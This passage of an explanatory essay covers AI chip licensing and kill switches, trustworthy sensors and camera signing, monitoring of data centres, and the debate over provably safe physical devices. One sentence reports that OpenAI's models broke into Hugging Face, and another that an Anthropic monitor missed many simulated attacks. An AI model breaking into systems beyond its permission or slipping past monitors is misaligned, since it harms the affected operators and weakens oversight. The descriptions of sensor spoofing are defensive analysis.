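Petrie's 2024 report mentions a two-thirds rule as one possibility. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, and four could stop the chips by refusing. The mathematics cannot ensure that the parties are independent, and a government that controlled four of the nine could stop the chips on its own. In the 2025 design the public keys are also part of the circuit, so nobody could replace an untrustworthy party on chips that were already in use.

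### What exists so far

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security built a working demonstration of an off-switch for a leased AI model. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a customer who runs the model on its own servers, but whom the model's owner doesn't trust with the weights. The developers put the model inside an enclave, a protected region of an Intel processor, together with a usage meter and an off-switch that the customer couldn't remove.

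The developers said the demonstration was not necessarily ready for use. It ran on general-purpose processors, which limited its performance, and it still lacked countermeasures against some hardware attacks. Researchers have since extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, so a customer with physical access might be able to defeat this kind of switch.

Licensing for AI chips has advanced more in design than in manufacture. Petrie's 2025 work specifies the blocks and analyses possible attacks, but does not report a manufactured chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining licensing firmware with monitoring software, so that a chip's licence would be renewed only after auditors received evidence that its past use followed the rules. CNAS considers existing licensing technology a starting point that needs hardening against sophisticated attacks, according to Axios' *The scramble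 to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

AI companies have built faster switches in software. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a procedure in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a fail-closed rule carried out by people, since they must pause the activity if they are still unsure.

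OpenAI's procedure begins only if the monitor detects something, and monitors miss a lot. Axios reports that Anthropic tested one of its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Chip licensing has a similar limitation. A proof can establish how soon a chip stops after the issuer withholds a token, but the issuer still has to know when to withhold it.

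### Kill switches in US law

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on chip security, does not require kill switches. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it for the defence bill in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the earlier clause stating that the Act does not require them.

That wording does not ban kill switches. Another clause preserves the Secretary's existing enforcement powers. The amendment also requires Commerce to study ways to prevent tampering and, if the Secretary thinks it appropriate, unauthorised use. But it exempts chips inside the United States, so any switch Commerce eventually required under this law would not cover American data centres, where much of the most advanced AI development takes place.

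The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence bill, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A sales ban doesn't require a kill switch, but it has no effect on chips that have already been smuggled. Foster's planned licence requirement would come much closer to offline licensing than a sales ban would.

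### Nvidia and the Chinese regulators

The dispute became public on July 31, 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that such features would create single points of failure and help hackers.

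Part of this objection doesn't apply to offline licensing. A back door gives an outsider secret access to a system, but the owner of a licensed chip knows about the restriction and delivers the licences to the chip. If the design is public, outsiders can check that a licence only adds to a meter. Nvidia also already has some power over its customers' chips. Public documents indicate that the H100 runs only firmware with an approved signature, so whoever holds the signing key could produce an update that disables the chip, although the owner would have to install it.

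The commercial objection is harder to answer. Chinese customers would have good reason to avoid a chip that a US regulator could stop, and publishing the design would confirm that the regulator had this power. Petrie replies that licensing might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A restricted chip may be better than none, but this argument weakens as Chinese companies produce better chips.

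### A target for attackers

Attackers have targeted safety systems. In 2017, hackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and planted malware, later named Triton, in the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers detected an error and stopped the plant, which led to the attack's discovery. The fail-closed design may have prevented something much worse, but the attackers still caused a shutdown.

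A licensing system would be a much larger target. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable every chip that depended on them. A thief who copied enough of the keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who cut off the issuer's communications could stop the chips for as long as the outage lasted. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, dedicated devices to hold the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from any one theft or loss.

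These measures make an attack harder, but a country that runs its hospitals and power grid on licensed chips would still be adding a way for them all to fail at once. This is a strong argument for limiting the kill switch to large AI clusters, and for using long-lasting tokens where a quick stop isn't essential.

### Abuse of power

An issuer could also use the switch against a commercial rival, a critic or another country. Requiring several signatures helps if the signatories have different interests. Clear rules for renewal would help too, because a refusal that broke them would be easier to challenge.

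But each condition attached to a licence gives the issuer more power. Tim Fist, one of the three researchers behind the CNAS proposal, told Wired that developers might be allowed to deploy a model only if it scored above a threshold on a safety test. Whoever chose the test and the threshold would then have a say in which models could be deployed. A proof can show that a chip follows its signatories' instructions, but it can't show that the signatories are using their power fairly.

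### Chips already sold and copied weights

Most designs do nothing about chips already in use. A firmware update could reach some of them, and Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. These incentives would work on large companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but they would give a smuggler no reason to install the update.

The problem shrinks as hardware ages. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch, if computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. Old chips could still run existing models for much longer.

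That matters because a kill switch only stops the chips that have it. If someone has copied a model's weights to unlicensed hardware, the copy keeps running after every licensed chip has stopped. Aguirre recognised in 2022 that people could avoid control by using chips without locks, unless strong laws prevented it.

Supporters of chip controls answer that very few companies can make the most advanced hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each controlled good in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If those companies built licensing into every new chip, a secret project would struggle to gather enough unlicensed chips to train a frontier model.

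The argument is much weaker for running a model than for training one, because running a single copy takes far fewer chips. If a model's weights are already public, licensing could limit how many copies run on new hardware but could not shut the model down.

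## Sensors whose readings can be trusted

Many safeguards depend on a measurement. A geofenced drone needs its correct position, a sealed enclosure has to detect drilling, and an inspector may rely on a camera instead of a visit. Proofs usually assume that these measurements are correct. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, for example, proposes to prove that a car does only what a mathematical model of careful driving allows, "given correct sensor data". If the data are wrong, the car may crash even though the theorem is true.

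Tegmark and Omohundro list "provably valid sensors" among their challenge problems. The phrase, like "verified sensor", can refer to three different claims:

| Claim | What supports it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The data came from this device, unaltered | A digital signature | Someone copies the key, or gets the device to sign other data |
| Nobody has tampered with the device | Seals, tamper sensors and zeroization | An attacker gets past them, or the device had a hidden flaw on delivery |
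| The reading matches the world | Several different sensors, physical challenges, inspections | The sensor receives a false signal or looks at a staged scene |

Suppose somebody holds a match to a sealed thermometer that signs its readings, and it reports 60°C in a room at 20°C. The signature is valid, the case is intact, and the reading is accurate for the thermometer's tip, but it is not the temperature of the room.

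### How a camera signs a picture

The best-known system for signing pictures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its standard attaches a signed record of origin and editing to a file. For a new photograph, it works roughly like this:

1. The camera computes a short fingerprint of the image file.
2. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as that the camera created it. The fingerprint goes in as one of them and ties the record to this file.
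3. It signs the set with its private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. Later, a program called a validator recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list.

If somebody changes a protected part of the file, the fingerprints no longer match. But C2PA (2025) states that the system does not assess whether the recorded information is true. The validator will accept a false statement if a trusted signer has signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds that attackers can strip the record from a file and attach a new one with different assertions.

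### What went wrong at Nikon

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera that included an "Authenticity Service", which signed pictures under the C2PA standard (Nikon, 2025). Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken.

The weakness was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), Horshack moved a memory card from a camera without the signing feature to one with it. The second camera then combined a picture on the card with a new exposure taken with the lens cap on. The result was in effect the old picture with a valid signature, and it passed an official online check. Horshack later did the same with an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

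Nobody had stolen a key or opened the camera. The signature was also correct in the narrow sense that this camera really had signed this file. The missing guarantee was a rule about what the camera may sign, such as:

Every picture the camera signs as a new photograph depends only on light readings that its own sensor has just made.

The multiple-exposure mode breaks this rule because it accepts a file from the memory card. If Nikon's engineers had written the rule down and tried to prove that every mode follows it, the proof should have failed for this one.

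Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate the certificates it had already issued, but that wasn't enough to stop the forgeries. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. The available validators also didn't check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack turned that check on, the forged pictures failed it.

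Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). In the April 2026 report, one of Adobe's validators still accepted the signature on Horshack's AI image. Another company's validator rejected it, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. In the standard method, the validator queries the issuer online about one certificate at a time, which can reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that validators could instead download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but the C2PA standard forbids this. A validator that skips the check fails open rather than closed, because it accepts the picture even though the certificate may have been revoked.

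### Other gaps in the standard

The same team carried out what it describes as the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. The team found that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a file without detection, because the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp. A proof that the signature scheme is unforgeable would not have exposed this flaw, since the attacker never forges the camera's signature.

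The standard also lets a camera leave parts of a file out of the fingerprint. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out the location so that people could remove it later for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one picture, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. C2PA says adding a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires prevents failures from this cause.

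Krawetz has developed a rival way of signing files, so the team isn't entirely neutral, but anyone with the test files can repeat these checks. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions. They conclude that C2PA is promising but not ready for legal evidence or financial disclosures.

### From the lens to the signature

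A phone app that signs pictures has a more basic problem than Nikon's, because it receives pixels from the operating system and cannot verify that they came from the camera. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes encrypting and authenticating the data between the image sensor and the processor, then signing it in a protected part of that processor. This would prevent an attacker from inserting a fake video stream along the way.

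*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) similarly concludes that ordinary offline cameras cannot support high-confidence results without secure hardware. The report comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA and so has no obvious motive to play down the standard. The report also warns about attacks that make a genuine picture look fake. For example, somebody might run a real news photograph through an AI editor, change almost nothing, then cite the "AI-modified" label as evidence that the event never happened.

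Perfectly securing every step from lens to signature would not stop someone from pointing the camera at a screen. The camera would still have recorded that light at that time, so every statement it signs could be true. *Origin Lens* (2026), a paper on an app for checking pictures, calls screen capture the "analog hole" and uses watermarks and other clues as additional evidence. A depth sensor can also help because a screen is flat, unlike a street, but an attacker may try to fool that sensor as well.

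### False physical signals

Pointing a camera at a screen uses the sensor as its makers intended. Other attacks use signals that the sensor should ignore. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of such attacks, divide the underlying weaknesses into two classes. A sensor may respond to the right kind of signal at the wrong strength or frequency, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound that no person can hear. Or it may respond to an entirely different kind of signal:

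- **Sound** can disturb the tiny moving parts in motion sensors, so that a device measures movement that isn't happening.
- **Light** can make some microphones record sounds that nobody made. Very bright light can also blind an optical sensor.
- **Radio waves and other electromagnetic signals** can enter through a sensor's wiring, which acts as an antenna. Researchers have produced false touches on touchscreens in this way.

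As with forged satellite signals, a signature doesn't help, because the reading is already false when the device signs it. A tamper sensor that detects drilling or cut wires may not help either, because the attacker may never touch the device.

An adversary model for these attacks is hard to write. Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven kinds, from acoustic to electrical, and use a seven-by-seven grid to show how one kind can turn into another. A sensor is vulnerable if some chain of conversions leads from a signal the attacker can send to an electrical signal inside the sensor. One attack on microphones converts light to heat, heat to movement, and movement to electricity. The grid helps designers search for such chains, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

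Many of the attacks have worked only in laboratories, and some studies suggest they would be less practical outside them. The review still concludes that no feature of the larger system, including multiple sensors, fully defends against the attacks.

### Asking the world a question

A signed random number shows that a reply is fresh, and a physical challenge applies the same idea to a measurement. It is easiest to use with active sensors, such as sonar, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. The sensor stops sending at random moments, and if a signal still comes back, somebody else is producing it.

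Suppose the sensor is silent in a random tenth of its time slots, and an attacker sends a false echo in every slot. The attacker's chance of going undetected for 50 slots is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An attacker who notices each silence and stops at once could escape, so the method assumes that the sensor can check for a signal faster than the attacker can react. An attacker with better equipment could make that assumption false.

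*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes PyCRA, a system of this kind. Its developers tested it on magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and on detecting eavesdroppers near radio-frequency tags. They report that it detected attacks accurately and, in the encoder tests, could keep working during an attack.

Cameras and microphones usually emit no signal, so the challenge has to come from their surroundings. In 2025 researchers at Cornell demonstrated lamps that flicker in a secret pattern too faint for people to notice. Video of the scene contains the pattern, and edited parts no longer match it. An inspector could also place a display in a camera's view and send the display a new random number every minute. This would expose an old recording, but not a staged scene around the display.

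### Combining sensors when some are lying

Tegmark and Omohundro propose checking redundant sensors against each other, and ask for a formal framework that measures how much reliability this adds. Part of that framework has existed for simple quantities, such as temperature or time, since the 1980s, when the computer scientist Keith Marzullo worked out how to combine readings from clocks that may be wrong. Computers use a variant of his method to set their clocks over the internet.

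Each of n sensors reports an interval, such as "between 19 and 21 degrees". A sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value. Assume that at most f of the sensors are incorrect, whether through faults or attacks. Marzullo's rule is:

Find every point that lies in at least n − f of the intervals. Report the smallest interval that contains all those points.

The true value is one of the points that the rule collects, because at least n − f sensors are correct and all their intervals contain the true value.

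Take three thermometers that report [19, 21], [20, 22] and [30, 32], with f = 1. The rule looks for points in at least two intervals. To find them, a program can move up the scale, adding one to a count where an interval starts and subtracting one after it ends:

- From 19 the count is 1.
- From 20 to 21 it is 2.
- Above 21 it is 1 again, and above 22 it is 0.
- From 30 to 32 it is 1.

The answer is [20, 21], a narrower range than any of the three reports. If at most one thermometer is wrong, the temperature is certainly in that range.

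An absurd false reading does little harm because the rule ignores it. A cleverer attacker would make the third thermometer report [18, 23]. That interval covers both of the others, so every point from 19 to 22 now lies in at least two intervals, and the answer becomes [19, 22]. This is three times as wide as before but still contains the true value.

How far the attacker can stretch the answer depends on f. Call its lowest and highest points a and b. Each lies in at least n − f intervals, so at most f intervals miss a and at most f miss b. At least n − 2f intervals therefore contain both, and each of these is at least as wide as the answer. This gives three cases:

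- **Fewer than a third of the sensors are wrong.** Then n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one of the intervals containing both points comes from a correct sensor. The answer is no wider than that sensor's own report.
- **At least a third but fewer than half are wrong.** Some interval still contains both points, but it may be the attacker's. The answer is no wider than the widest report, and a sensor that always reports suspiciously wide intervals is easy to exclude.
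- **Half or more are wrong.** The attacker can make the answer as wide as they like. If two of four sensors report 20 degrees and the other two report 30, nobody can tell from the readings which pair is right.

The rule sometimes reveals that its assumption is false. If the thermometers report [19, 20], [24, 25] and [30, 32], no point lies in two intervals, so at least two thermometers must be wrong. But if two wrong thermometers agree on [30, 32] and the only correct one reports [19, 21], the rule returns [30, 32] without warning.

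### Estimating a moving system

A controller often needs quantities that no single sensor measures, such as a train's position and speed together. In 2014 Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi studied this problem for linear systems, in which each new state is a fixed matrix times the last one. An attacker controls q of the p sensors and can make them report anything. Leaving aside measurement noise, the controller can work out the true state from a series of readings if and only if it meets this condition:

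Whichever 2q sensors are removed, the remaining ones are still enough to determine the state.

The number is 2q because an attacker can exploit any two states that only 2q sensors can tell apart. The attacker can divide those sensors into two groups of q. If the train is in state x, the attacker makes the first group report as if the train were in state y. If the train is in state y, the attacker makes the second group report as if the train were in state x. The controller receives the same readings in both cases, so no method can tell which state the train is in.

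The number of attacked sensors, q, must be less than half the total, p, because otherwise removing 2q sensors leaves none. That condition is necessary but not always enough. Suppose a train has two position sensors and three speedometers, and an attacker controls one position sensor. If the two position readings differ by a constant kilometre, the speedometer readings can't show which is right, even though only a fifth of the sensors are under attack. With three position sensors and two speedometers, the controller can cope with any one attacked sensor, because removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, and its successive readings also give the speed.

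### Sensors that fail together

Both results assume a limit on the number of bad sensors, and that limit can't be proved mathematically. Engineers often justify it by assuming that sensors fail independently. If three independent sensors are each wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. If they also share a flaw that makes all three fail together 0.5% of the time, the risk rises to about 0.53%, almost 18 times as high. Adding six more sensors of the same model wouldn't reduce the 0.5%, because they would have the same flaw.

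In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wings, froze in nearly the same position. The flight computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working, because its reading differed from the other two. They then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. The voting logic worked as designed, but the design assumed that at most one sensor would be wrong.

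Attackers can look for shared flaws deliberately. Xiao and colleagues note that most studies let the attacker practise on an identical device first, and a method that works on one sensor will probably work on others of the same model. A supplier could also be the attacker. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *SenTrojan* that someone with access to sensors before delivery can plant hidden flaws in them and trigger these later with a physical signal. They did this with 14 sensors that work on six physical principles. If one supplier provided all nine sensors in a system, a careful engineer would have to assume that f could be nine.

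The number of different suppliers and physical principles is a safer guide to a sensor system's reliability than the number of sensors. A camera, a weighing scale and a radiation detector from three manufacturers share fewer weaknesses than three cameras do. The mixed set may still share a power supply, a clock or the program that combines the readings, and a flaw in any of these could make all three sensors useless at once.

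### Inspecting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't always be at every site, so for decades it has left sensors such as cameras and seals on other people's property. Its Next Generation Surveillance System, introduced from the 2010s, signs and encrypts pictures inside a tamper-protected camera module. One type of electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre that holds a container or door shut, and records when anyone opens the loop.

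These devices combine all three kinds of support. Signatures protect the pictures, the housings reveal tampering, and inspectors return to compare the records with the material. A camera over a storage pond can show whether anybody moved a fuel container between two visits, though not what is inside it. If an inspector measured the contents on the first visit, an unbroken record lets the agency rely on that measurement without repeating it.

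The IAEA's equipment can't stop a government from removing it. Iran took out 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, and the IAEA later reported that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. But Iran could not remove the cameras secretly. An inspection agreement can treat a missing record as a warning in itself, much as a fail-closed device treats a missing signal.

### Checking what a data centre does

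An agreement to limit AI training would need similar evidence about computer chips. Baker and colleagues propose two kinds of monitoring device that inspectors could add to existing data centres. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, so that a protected computer could compare it with the work the owner has declared. Analog sensors, such as power meters, would measure how much work the chips do in total. Inspectors would also rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to check that the owner described it accurately.

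The power check compares metered electricity use with the amount the declared work should have needed. Suppose 10,000 chips each draw one kilowatt for 30 days. The meter should show 7,200 megawatt-hours. If the combined error of the meter and the estimates is 2%, 144 megawatt-hours could go unexplained, enough to run 200 chips for the month. Whether that matters depends on the agreement, but inspectors can estimate how much undeclared use they might have missed.

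An owner could try to hide extra computation by declaring a wastefully written program and secretly running a faster version. The faster version might finish the same work in 80% of the time, leaving the chips free for something secret. Inspectors therefore need to estimate the fastest speed that any version could reach, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The owner could also bring in power through a cable that bypasses the meter. A sealed meter's signed reading would still be correct for the current that passed through it but would miss the rest, so somebody has to inspect the wiring.

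Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reveal what kind of work a chip is doing if a well-resourced government wanted to disguise it. They think this might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record the power use of each type of work. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but have a link to the outside that is fast enough to send text to users and too slow for a large training run. The network sensor would then only have to measure the amount of data, not interpret it.

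Cameras and visiting inspectors could be used immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart, and the nuclear equipment offers a tested model for them. The specialised devices are much less mature. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies they describe had yet to be built or stress-tested, and they left open whether any existing power sensor would be suitable. These systems are therefore best regarded as designs, although power meters and network taps are ordinary products.

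### Sensors that report only one event

A data centre's owner may refuse any sensor that could leak its secrets, and most people wouldn't want a camera in their home even if it signed its pictures securely. In the 2024 online debate about provable safety, Omohundro also suggested networks of sensors with a proof that they transmit nothing unless they detect a specified event. Rival countries might then accept sensors on their territory that detect hidden AI projects and reveal nothing else. Omohundro admitted that he didn't yet understand well how this would play out.

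The privacy half of the idea has a clear specification:

If two histories of what the sensor observes contain the specified event at the same times, the sensor's output must be identical in both, including its timing.

This rule compares two runs, as the constant-timing rule for a login program does. If it holds, someone who sees only the output learns nothing about the scene except when the event happened.

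The event a sensor should report can be hard to define. "The temperature is above 50 degrees" is easy to formalise, but "a person is in the room" is not. *How can we stop smart sensors from spying on us?* (Warden, 2019) described small camera modules that use machine learning to recognise a person and then switch on one output wire. The recognition program can't be proved correct because nobody has a formal definition of a person. If the program has a hidden bias, the wire might signal something else, such as whether a particular person is present.

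Engineers could avoid this problem by proving a weaker guarantee, that the module sends one bit a minute whatever the recognition program does. Even a malicious program could then leak at most 1,440 bits (180 bytes) a day, which is far too little for a video but enough for a short password. As with the verified agent framework, the proof would cover only the small program around the AI.

Arms-control researchers have built devices on the same principle, though without such proofs. In 2000 American scientists showed Russian experts a system that measured plutonium in a closed container. The detailed measurements could have revealed weapon secrets, so an "information barrier" kept them inside the equipment and displayed only red or green lights. Britain and Norway later developed another barrier together. Both sides must be able to trust the device, because the host worries that it leaks secrets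 and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the green light. One solution is to build ten identical copies, let the inspector choose one at random to use, and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one copy, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the inspector will use it.

Less work has gone into civilian versions. FAS's *Privacy at the Sensor* (2021) urged the US government to fund public-space sensors whose privacy protections citizens could verify for themselves. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for robots that need a full video stream, existing methods can't guarantee that every sensitive object is concealed. A sensor that sends one bit is much easier to make private, because its designers can limit what leaves the device without having to find everything in the picture that should be hidden.

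## Proofs about physical things: the unpickable lock and the DNA synthesiser

Most of the proofs described so far are about programs or digital circuits, and they take the physical facts as given. The drone proof, for example, assumes that the drone can brake at 5 m/s². Some proposals call for proving the physical claim itself, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such proofs technically feasible soon. Proposed examples include a mechanical lock that nobody can pick and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make a pathogen.

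### Dickson's objection

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of such proposals. Dickson argues that a proof requires a complete set of rules and symbols, which nobody has for the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the program was free of certain bugs, but not that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

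A model also needs data about the starting state, and in biology both the rules and the data are missing. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Google scientists needed 1,400 terabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes.

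Dickson expects proofs about simplified models to keep making cars and drones safer, but the guarantees would cover only rough approximations of what the machines do, and only for short periods.

### Ammann's reply

Ammann replied in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but not that the model has to be precise. The model can allow for more outcomes than are really possible, as long as the real outcome is always among them.

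For example, suppose a 2-kilowatt heater warms a tank holding 100 kg of water, which starts at 30°C or less. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,186 joules, so in an hour the heater can raise the water's average temperature by at most

(2,000 × 3,600) / (100 × 4,186) ≈ 17.2 degrees.

The average therefore stays below 48°C for that hour. The calculation ignores heat lost through the walls, which would only make the water cooler. It also works without an exact starting temperature, which answers Dickson's point about data, at least for a tank.

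The bound assumes that nothing else heats the water. Ammann's second layer of protection is a monitor that compares the model with sensor readings. Here the model allows a rise of about 0.29 degrees a minute. If the thermometer reading rises faster, the model must be wrong, and the monitor switches the heater off. This works only if switching off that heater makes the tank safe, which it may not do if somebody has added a second one.

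Ammann also answers the complaint about short periods. An advanced controller, such as an AI system, can run the equipment as long as a simple backup controller could still bring it back to safety. The proof then has to cover only the next couple of steps. If those steps would put the equipment in a state the backup could not recover it from, the backup takes over immediately.

An over-estimate can be too wide to be useful. Omohundro gives a simple example in the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024). If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0. But a method that tracks only ranges subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest, and the smallest from the largest, which gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into 100 pieces narrows this to between −0.01 and 0.01. With ten unknown quantities, though, splitting each range into 100 pieces produces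 100^10, or 10^20, combinations to check. Better methods track how the quantities depend on one another, but this becomes harder as a system gets more complicated, and a living cell is far more complicated than a tank of water.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the idea that useful over-estimates are feasible "risible" and the programme "vaporware". Hatfield-Dodds added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This last point goes too far, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that the monitor checks. But the request for a working demonstration was fair, and the two sides had already found a good candidate for one.

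### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed simulating mechanical locks and the ways people pick them, then producing designs that provably cannot be opened by mechanical picking. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. The prediction was that nobody would try, or that the project would fail in design, in manufacture or at the hands of a lockpicker. Goldhaber accepted, on these terms:

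- By the end of 2026 there must be a formally verified design, with a proof that covers mechanical picking, and at least three matching physical locks. Otherwise Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and lockpickers may study it in advance.
- Goldhaber wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed, for instance at the hacker conference Defcon. If anyone succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
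- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt on them, each side gives half its stake to charity.

Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds, and so needs at least about a 9% chance of winning to break even on average. Goldhaber had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months but saw none, and later put the probability below 10% without conceding.

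By early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a verified design, let alone made three copies, so Hatfield-Dodds is very likely to win at the end of the month. The result will be weak evidence about whether a lock proved unpickable would resist expert lockpickers, because apparently nobody has tested one. AI systems became far better at finding proofs during the bet, but that alone did not produce a lock. This fits Dickson's argument that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, although the simplest explanation may be that nobody wanted to pay for the project.

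### What counts as picking

The most obvious specification is that the lock opens only when every pin inside it is at the right height. Ordinary door locks already satisfy this, but a lockpicker can still open them by moving the pins to the right height with something other than the key.

A stricter specification requires a correctly cut key to be in the lock, but an attacker can meet it by making one. Hackaday's *Making The Most Pick-Proof Lock Yet* (2026) describes a design by the YouTube channel Works By Design, in which the key turns away from the opening before it meets the pins, leaving no clear path for a tool. The lock initially stumped a locksmith who had seen the computer model. About two weeks later, according to Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026), the lockpicker Lock Noob opened it by making a key. The pins marked a blank key wherever it was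 still too high, and Lock Noob spent over an hour filing down those places and trying again. Nobody had formally verified this lock, but a proof of the stricter specification would have held, because the lock opened only for a correctly cut key.

What the attacker exploited was information. A better specification would be:

If two locks differ only in their correct keys, and an attacker tries the same wrong keys in both, everything the attacker can observe must be the same.

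A lock with six pins, each with seven possible heights, has 7^6 = 117,649 possible keys. If a failed attempt reveals only that the key is wrong, trying them all at ten seconds each takes almost two weeks. If each attempt also reveals which pins are at the right height, seven test keys, each cut to a single height across all six pins, are enough to work out the whole combination.

Omohundro suggests meeting this specification by separating two functions that the same parts perform in most locks, reading the key and checking it. No information about the correct key would then reach the parts an attacker can touch.

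The proof still needs a list of "everything the attacker can observe", which might include the force needed to turn the key, sounds, marks on soft metal and X-ray images. People discussing the bet asked whether a key-shaped device with movable teeth and pressure sensors would count as a pick, and whether a robot arm could take the real key from its owner's pocket. One wanted to settle the definition first. Another replied that finding a definition was a large part of the project, so an arbiter should judge it afterwards. Somebody would also have to decide whether trying every key counts as picking, since a person with a full set of the minimum 1,000 could do it in under three hours.

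The proof also needs a model of the metal. Over-estimation works well for manufacturing errors, because a proof can cover every pin between 4.98 and 5.02 mm long. It helps less against someone who bends or wears down the parts. In the Works By Design lock, a plastic pin added to frustrate this kind of attack tore during the attempt. Omohundro makes the same point about steel beams. An engineer's model of how they bend may be excellent, but it can be wrong for a beam that an adversary has weakened at the factory. Omohundro argues that the formal model must therefore include such weaknesses.

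A monitor would not help much either, because detecting that the door has opened does not undo a burglary. The lock could jam after several failed attempts, but then a vandal could keep the owner out.

### Making only what is on a list

A DNA synthesiser receives a sequence, written in a four-letter alphabet, as a computer file and assembles the corresponding molecule. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". This could mean that the machine refuses to make particular sequences, or that it refuses to make anything with a dangerous function. Dickson's argument about simulating human bodies applies only to the second meaning.

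Omohundro wrote in the discussion of Ammann's reply that the proposal had never been to judge which DNA is safe. A body such as a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and a gatekeeper would check every request against it:

The machine starts a job only if the requested sequence is on the approved list.

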